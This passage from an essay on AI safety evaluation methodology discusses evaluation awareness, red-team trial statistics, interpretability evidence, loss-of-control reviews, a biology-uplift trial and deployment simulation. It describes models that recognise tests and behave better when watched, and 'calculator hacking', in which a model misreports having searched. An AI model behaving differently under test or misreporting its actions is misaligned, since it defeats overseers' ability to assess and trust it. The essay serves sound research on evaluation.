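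Researchers can instead alter the internal signal directly, which is called steering. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering changed safety-relevant behaviour. Steering is the closest available method to an experiment on recognition itself, but strong steering can damage a model in other ways. At some of the settings Heidari and colleagues used, one model returned empty responses, which a tester could mistake for harmless ones. Nayan and colleagues guarded against a similar error by also steering in random directions, which did not produce the changes they saw when steering along the signal.

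Together, these experiments make it likely that recognition affects the behaviour of some models, but they do not supply the two rows of the invented table for any particular safeguard. To get those, testers would have to steer or reframe the same requests with and without the safeguard, and show that the steering or reframing changed nothing else that affects harm.

### What a clean result can prove

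In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), when every attempt fails, we can infer something about deployment only if there were enough trials to detect the harm, the test inputs represent those in deployment, and the model has not merely learned to pass these particular tests.

Only the number of trials has an exact formula. Let p₁ be the rate of harm if the model is unsafe and p₀ the rate if it is acceptable. After n independent trials without a failure,

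odds that the model is unsafe = earlier odds × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench is a public collection of 520 harmful requests. If p₁ is 1 per cent and p₀ is half that, a clean result on all of them divides the odds by about 14, which is strong evidence. If p₁ is 0.1 per cent, it divides the odds by only 1.3. Dividing them by ten would take about 4,600 trials at that rate, and about 460,000 for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Kaur's audit of eight sets of tests found that they were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

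For common harms, a test can be reassuring even if the model sometimes fails. If p₁ is 1 per cent, testers should expect about five failures in 520 trials of an unsafe model and two or three in an acceptable one, so only one failure in 520 trials is evidence that the model is acceptable.

The formula must use the rates of harm under test, and evaluation awareness can make these the same for acceptable and unsafe models. Suppose an acceptable model does harm in 0.1 per cent of runs everywhere. An unsafe one does harm in 4 per cent of runs, or 0.1 per cent when it recognises a test. If the unsafe model recognises every test, p₁ equals p₀, the fraction in brackets is 1, and even a million trials without harm leave the odds unchanged.

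If the model fails to spot a fifth of the tests, however, its rate under test is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.88 per cent. A clean result on 520 requests then divides the odds by about 59. So testers don't need to disguise every test, as long as the disguised ones resemble deployment in the other ways that matter.

A reproducible failure supports a different claim, that the model can cause the harm. This claim corresponds to "it works somewhere", and no number of trials without a failure can refute it when the harm is rare. It implies little about how often customers will encounter the harm, because a skilled tester may have found a prompt that hardly anyone would write.

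### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of a model, may seem to offer a way around the problem. As with comparative process tracing, the hope is that if researchers found the mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests, they could check that it was intact instead of testing every kind of request.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They use Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question. Observing that an internal pattern accompanies refusal shows only that the pattern helps predict refusal. Changing the pattern and seeing refusal change shows that the intervention works under the conditions tested. To show that a different pattern would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted, researchers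 need even stronger assumptions.

None of these findings establishes that the pattern will control refusal when customers make new kinds of requests. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that researchers identified using one set of prompts and that proved brittle on another. A successful intervention on a model's internals, like a successful trial, therefore needs a separate argument that its result will hold in the target setting. Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability as the way to determine when such conclusions carry over.

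Nayan and colleagues show how purely observational evidence can mislead. Gemma 2 9B seemed able to distinguish tests from real use, with an AUROC of 0.676. When the researchers used prompts in which exam-style formatting no longer correlated with being a test, the AUROC fell to 0.508, barely better than guessing. The model had been responding mainly to the format, so someone who relied on the first score would have wrongly expected it to recognise realistic tests.

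Joshi and colleagues are right that each claim should match its evidence, but a user of a safeguard does not usually need the strongest kind of causal knowledge they describe, which is what would have happened in one particular conversation. The average effect of using the safeguard in deployment matters more to the user. Deployment involves a different population from the tests, so more detailed knowledge of individual test runs does not reveal that effect unless the same mechanism operates there.

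### Evidence about loss of control

The difficulty is greatest for the most serious risks. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could leave their developers unable to predict or steer them. The eight properties included strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the results would generalise to real deployment.

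No study got the top rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. They selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

Results with low external validity can be wrong in either direction. Uuk and colleagues warn that artificial tests may understate the real risk, but a contrived situation may also exaggerate it by provoking behaviour that would almost never occur in ordinary use. A general rating of a study's external validity is also of limited use, because a result may export to one target and not to another. For example, a test in which an agent works alone on a company's files is better evidence about agents in that job than about a chatbot that can only answer questions.

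The review covers systems released up to mid-2025, and its rating of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, already needs to be read with care. It rated this "weakly implausible", mainly because the best study it included had a negative result. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested can often tell tests from real use, which is one part of situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues also say this rating is the most sensitive to how they scored the studies.

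Some gaps in the evidence may be impossible to close, because nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to find out whether it would escape control. Uuk and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should not demand the same quality of evidence for every kind of risk.

### Whether a model helps novices in the laboratory

Testing whether access to a model helps people requires a trial with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks modelled on the way a laboratory produces a virus from its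 genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

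The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result is not evidence that the models were useless.

Other results suggest some benefit. Among people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers monitored 22 steps, and people with models were more likely to reach 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that combined the tasks, and used it to estimate a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

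Exporting this result to newer models changes the treatment itself. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, explain things better or help with steps where the old ones failed. The trial can't show how much difference this makes, because no participant used a newer model.

Knowing where the old models failed might help predict a new model's effect. The old models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so people with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. In an invented example, 40 per cent of novices get the right materials and a quarter of those finish a task, so 10 per cent succeed. If a short study finds that a new model raises the share who get the right materials to 80 per cent, the predicted success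 rate is 20 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the new model does not help with the later steps, and that the people it helps through the first step are as able as those who completed it before. The 20 per cent estimate is too low if the model also helps with later steps, and too high if the people it helps through the first step are less able. A second trial that recorded each step could test both assumptions, and would be much better evidence than the calculation.

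Exporting the result to skilled users is harder still, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so the two groups don't overlap. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous experience changed the benefit in growing cells, but they could compare only novices with slightly more experienced novices. Researchers would have to enrol experts to find out whether they gain more, because they can spot a model's mistakes, or less, because they need less help.

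The study also had several support factors that a real target setting might lack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers had also arranged for the models to run without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. But participants had a fixed number of hours and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

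*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every such trial state the users, tasks, working conditions and model version to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would extend them. By that standard, the results support only the claim that access to mid-2025 models did not produce a large, detectable rise in the share of Boston novices who completed these tasks within eight weeks.

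### Realistic tests, deployment data and narrower claims

The most direct way to make a test resemble deployment is to build it from real deployment conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a customer's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 judged these simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

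After the release, the company can compare the forecast with what happened. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI models. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and those tests were right 54 per cent of the time.

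The simulation's forecasts of the rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

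To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations with customers. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In this case, a selection node on the environment mattered more than one on the prompts.

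An agent's environment is harder to copy because its tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and imitated runs in pairs mistook the imitated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model also had the original code, past responses and other records, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The test shows that one model could not reliably tell the runs apart, but not that they would lead to the same rate of harm.

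These results come from OpenAI's study of its own method and data and exclude business customers and software that connects directly to its models. Outsiders can use public conversations to make forecasts instead. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

A company can also collect evidence after release by applying the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of conversations. This is the kind of small trial in the target setting that would have helped in Bangladesh, and it is inexpensive to run with software. Detecting the fall from 3.96 to 3.43 per cent in the invented example would take about 20,000 conversations in each group. But the company has to expose customers to the harm to measure it, which is acceptable if the harm is rudeness but not if it is help with weapons. Rare harms also require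 far more data. Detecting a halving of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would take nearly 5 million conversations in each group.

Simulation avoids exposing users to the model, but it can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. To test for such harms, testers still have to write difficult prompts, and the results are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it will do it.

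Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the full record of what an agent did, not only its final score. The record can show whether an agent passed by finding the answers online, failed because a tool was broken, or reached the right result through a dangerous step. In a test of airline customer service, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden almost half of leading agents' performance on one measure of consistency. Reading the records mainly strengthens the first premise of an export, that the test measured what it was meant to measure. It can also reveal conditions an agent depended on, which the user can then look for in deployment.

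When none of this produces good evidence about the target, the remaining option is to claim less. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case" that ties each claim to its evidence and to the uses that the evidence permits. If the evidence fails, the institution would have to restrict the use, find more evidence or withdraw the claim. The proposal is meant for systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but a developer could also write a Validity Case for a safeguard. The developer might claim only that the safeguard reduced harmful replies from one version of a model, in ordinary chat, without tools.

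A narrow claim is easier to defend, but it reduces risk only if the company limits the deployment to what the claim covers. In this example, the company would have to avoid releasing the model as an agent with tools until someone had tested the safeguard with those tools.
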